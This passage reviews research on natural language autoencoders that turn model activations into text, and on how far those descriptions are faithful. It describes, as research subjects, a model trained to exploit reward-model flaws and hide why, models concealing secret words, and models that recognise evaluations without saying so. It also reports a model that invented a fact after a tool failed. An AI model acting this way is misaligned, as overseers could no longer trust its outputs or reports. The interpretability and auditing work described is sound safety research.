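A low error therefore shows that a description carries information about the activation, but not that its sentences are true when read as ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls the first property sufficiency and contrasts it with faithfulness, which requires a description to give the activation's actual role in producing the output. If someone adds a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only to the extent that the added words change the reconstruction.

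Some true statements also earn no reward. Suppose one description implies that the activation is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and another that it is either (0, 1) or (0, −1). The best single guess is (0, 0) in both cases, with the same expected error, so the right description earns no more reward than the wrong one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a training signal based on the whole range of possible activations. Standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increased the unsupported details in them. The new signal kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

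### The cost of one false claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft study of one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, measured how little a single mistake in a description affects the reconstruction. For each activation, the test compared two descriptions by which one led the reconstructor to a closer reconstruction. Over 40 conversations, the NLA's description did better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Another model then changed a single claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original did better than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

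The angles between the vectors explain this. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. A one-word edit moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating the angles as the sides of a right-angled triangle gives a new error of

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

degrees, an increase of only 0.06. Denamganaï measured the same increase for the false edits, but 1.78 degrees for light paraphrases that kept every claim true. The reconstructor therefore penalized true claims in new words more than a false claim in the old ones.

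The study treats the NLA's own description as true. If that description already contained false details, some edits only replaced one false claim with another, which would pull the result towards 50%. All the edited claims were about the conversation, so the test doesn't cover claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

### Training on false summaries

An NLA first learns to imitate summaries written by Claude, so its accuracy may depend on those summaries. In a 2026 robustness test, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in whether these summaries were ordinary or deliberately false. After reinforcement learning, their fractions of variance explained (FVE) were almost equal, at 0.70 for the NLA that started from ordinary summaries and 0.68 for the other. But when a Claude model checked their claims against the text, the average accuracy was 7.6% for the first and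 0.7% for the second. Reinforcement learning had also lowered the first NLA's accuracy, which was 21% at the start.

A few true words may account for most of the FVE. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the summaries' final paragraph, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

Training did remove irrelevant additions. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, which may be why the false descriptions remained.

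This was a small model with a small training set, and its accuracy was far below that of Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. The result shows that reconstruction can stay good while accuracy falls sharply, though this may not happen in every NLA.

### A reconstructor that doesn't adapt

A false phrase usually helps reconstruction only if the reconstructor learns which activations the verbalizer uses it for. The oracle lens prevents this by keeping the reconstructor fixed while the oracle learns. If the oracle wrote "blackmail him" for an activation about gardening, the reconstructor would still return a vector for blackmail, and the error would stay high unless the oracle changed its description. In an NLA, the reconstructor could instead learn that "blackmail him" stands for gardening.

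Freezing the reconstructor limits private codes but doesn't rule them out. The oracle can still learn to use odd phrases that happen to produce a useful vector, or to add false phrases that are close enough to the subject to improve the reconstruction. A researcher could measure the benefit of freezing by training the same NLA with and without a frozen reconstructor.

So far, private codes don't seem to be the main problem with NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarizing the descriptions or removing contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also remove information.

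Denamganaï's results are consistent with this. In 60 conversations, the median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's reconstruction, compared with 15.2% for shuffling the words. About 5% of the paraphrases moved it by more than 25%, and nothing in their wording explained why. Most of the reconstructor's input therefore seems to be ordinary English, which can be false.

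### Comparing claims with the text

Claims about the text are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had a smaller Claude model extract each claim and judge whether the text supported it. About 64% of claims about the theme were supported, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA's description cited a real chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text's subject.

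The researchers also removed claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. On average, removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the results for individual texts were noisy, so the reconstructor provides only a weak check on whether a claim is true, as Denamganaï's test would suggest.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the comparison with the text part of the training of an NLA for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 received the text and four possible continuations, and gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. Training then added

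β(s − 5)/4

to the reward. A score of 5 changes nothing, a 9 adds β, and a 1 subtracts β.

When Bazzani and Mossing used this reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For an announcement from a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA invented references to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the new one described an academic event, "likely university setting". Using the reward only for the last 50 training steps, after 500 without it, improved accuracy and made the writing only slightly vaguer. But the judge neither rewarded nor penalised claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the reward didn't directly correct the claims that matter most to someone studying a model's hidden reasoning.

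A claim can also be true of the text without coming from the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses artificial stories and marketplace scenes made from a fixed template, so the researchers can work out what each activation can contain. If a description mentions a fact from a part of the template the model hasn't read yet, the verbalizer must have guessed it.

### Repetition across positions

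Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if the NLA repeats it at neighbouring tokens. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions also made each claim found in the final token's description. Claims that recurred were more often true.

Ten descriptions of neighbouring activations provide less evidence than ten independent ones would, because the activations have so much in common. A detail can also recur because the verbalizer tends to mention details of that kind. Some true claims appear only briefly. Bazzani and Mossing tested versions of Qwen3-8B that hide a secret word, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the reply than anywhere else.

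They found a different pattern in replies where Qwen had invented a fact after a tool failed. Descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. As a result, when an NLA read averages of several activations, averaging over more tokens helped reveal an invention until the window was longer than the invented passage, but made the secret word steadily harder to find. Repetition is therefore a better test for a lasting belief than for something the model represents at a single moment.

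A claim's meaning can also depend on the token where it appears. In one test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

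### Editing the description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing it should make it possible to change the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit a description z to get z′, reconstruct both, and steer with the difference:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change relative to the length of the activation. Using the difference should also cancel much of the reconstruction error, because the two descriptions share most of their words.

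The researchers tried this on the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", where the NLA had described a rabbit that steals carrots. In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered only at the line break. Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "a starving rabbit", but one steered version ended with "a ferocious mouse". At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at only about 50%, because some of the lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

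Replacing the whole activation with R(z′) had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5. The Haiku NLA was for the layer where earlier research had found that the model plans the rhyme. The Opus NLA may have been at the wrong layer.

A more basic objection is that the vector might only make the model more likely to write "mouse", because the edited description contains that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers edited descriptions of the formula to penalise even numbers instead of rewarding them. Steering with the resulting difference vector produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector, although the edit didn't mention any particular answer. However,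 the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up on Anthropic's public service.

Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a direction that affects the model. They are weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because a push towards "mouse" could work even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit". A more direct test would remove the rabbit from the description without substituting another animal, then check whether the rhyme disappears.

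### Changing the input

Researchers can't directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, but they can compare its descriptions across contexts where that belief should be more or less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 with transcripts of real use. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if at least one description referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned in its own text that it suspected a test.

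When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same, although some differences were within the noise. In six evaluations, the researchers also added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and the share rose or fell as expected. This second test is weaker evidence about the model's natural state, because the researchers had put the concept into the activations.

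These shares don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of flagging a transcript would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

even if the model never suspected anything. The researchers recommend using the shares only to compare conditions.

The comparison also can't fully separate the model's suspicion that it is being tested from the look of the text. Test questions are often recognizable, and the NLA sometimes named the benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA to asking the model whether it is being tested. A direct question lets the model search the whole text for clues it hadn't previously put together, and the model might lie. The verbalizer has only one activation, so they expect it to have less opportunity to add its own conclusions.

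### Support from other evidence

Sometimes a description leads to a prediction that researchers can check without the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

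Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model started writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

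The discovery is good evidence because the training data exist independently of the NLA. It doesn't confirm every description along the way, and one success can't show how often such leads fail.

The researchers used an attribution graph to check the rigged calculator case. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. This supports the NLA's suggestion that the model had worked out the answer before it received the tool's result.

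A match with SAE features is usually less informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that features generally supported the NLA's claims, but the claims were often more specific than the features. A feature for Korean history would support a description equally well whether it named the right king or the wrong one.

### Restating the prompt

A verbalizer might do well on many of these tests just by recovering the text from the activation and commenting on it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with a control reader, an ordinary copy of the same model that received the text instead of its activations. The questions covered facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table gives the average share of correct answers across six categories.

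| Reader | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the control reader on average. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a model to recover the original text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text. With activations from every position, this approach did about as well as the LatentQA verbalizer in most categories. These benchmarks therefore can't show that a verbalizer reports anything beyond the prompt.

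Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly accept that a language model could probably pass most of their own tests by reading the full text. They use the scores only to compare NLAs with one another. They also argue that an NLA can't copy its whole input, because its descriptions are shorter than many of the texts.

But an NLA may not need to copy much of the text to score well. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of a text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. One of their NLAs, which read 12 activations at once and reached an FVE of about 0.8, quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. Copying is therefore a danger when a verbalizer receives several activations, although it didn't clearly lower this NLA's scores on their other tests.

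The same researchers also report evidence that descriptions can add something. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English, using 32 versions of each question. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations. For almost every version, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

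Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable reader could infer everything in the descriptions from the text. The descriptions may still have revealed information that Qwen had extracted from the text but couldn't report when asked. Or the NLA may have learned to mention such traits from the Claude summaries in its warm start. Training another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of summary directly from the text would help separate these explanations.

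### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer is a language model, so it can also answer from its own knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained target models on invented people. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted common associations with their name. The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, despite having no training on these people. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target model, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so they were apparently guessing from the names.

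In the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained only the verbalizer on facts about people with invented names, then had it read activations from an ordinary Llama, the target model, which had never learned those facts. The verbalizer's answers still matched the facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the category. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each category had at most ten possible answers.

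The secret-word test of activation oracles avoids this problem because the oracle could not have learned the word from the prompts or from its own training. A verbalizer's output can therefore contain information found only in the target model, but a correct answer is good evidence of this only if the answer could not have come from the text or the verbalizer itself.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

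A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs in this way. Its automated system finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a program's random numbers in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one of 30.

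A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. Some versions of the predictor could also call one of the three tools up to five times. With the NLA, each call could cover 32 positions.

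None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after a Claude model spent a night trying to improve the instructions for using the tools. The predictor took the tools' output into account, but the cases where it helped were offset by cases where it was misleading or missed what mattered.

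The NLA's descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly connected the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases, even though sentences can in principle state such relations.

In a blog post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues note that safety auditors often ask a different kind of question, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something. Those cases also involve more sophisticated behaviour, which the model may represent more clearly. But they add that a claim about what a model believed often implies something about what it would otherwise have done. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and including a reader that has only the transcript in future case studies.

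### Finding a hidden objective

NLAs did better when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score replies during training. Those researchers had trained it on texts about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They had then trained it to act on 47 of the flaws and to hide the reason.

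An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with different sets of tools. It succeeded if its report showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. The agent could succeed without access to the training data when it had an NLA and could talk to the model. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that connected the added chocolate with known reward-model biases.

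SAEs didn't reliably improve the results with any set of tools. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that didn't include the invented study. In earlier work, agents succeeded with SAEs trained on the hidden model's own data.

The NLA's verbalizer, however, began as a copy of the hidden model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. When a description named the study, that knowledge might have come from the verbalizer's weights and not from the activation. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a particular activation contains, though it makes little difference to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often it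 mentions the study when the activations contain no information about it.

The NLA's advantage also depended on the conditions. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not reward models, while those trained on activations from just before the middle mentioned both. When the agent could search only the early training texts, it usually found the invented study without the NLA, which added nothing. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. The researchers had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, but the change may still have favoured the NLA.
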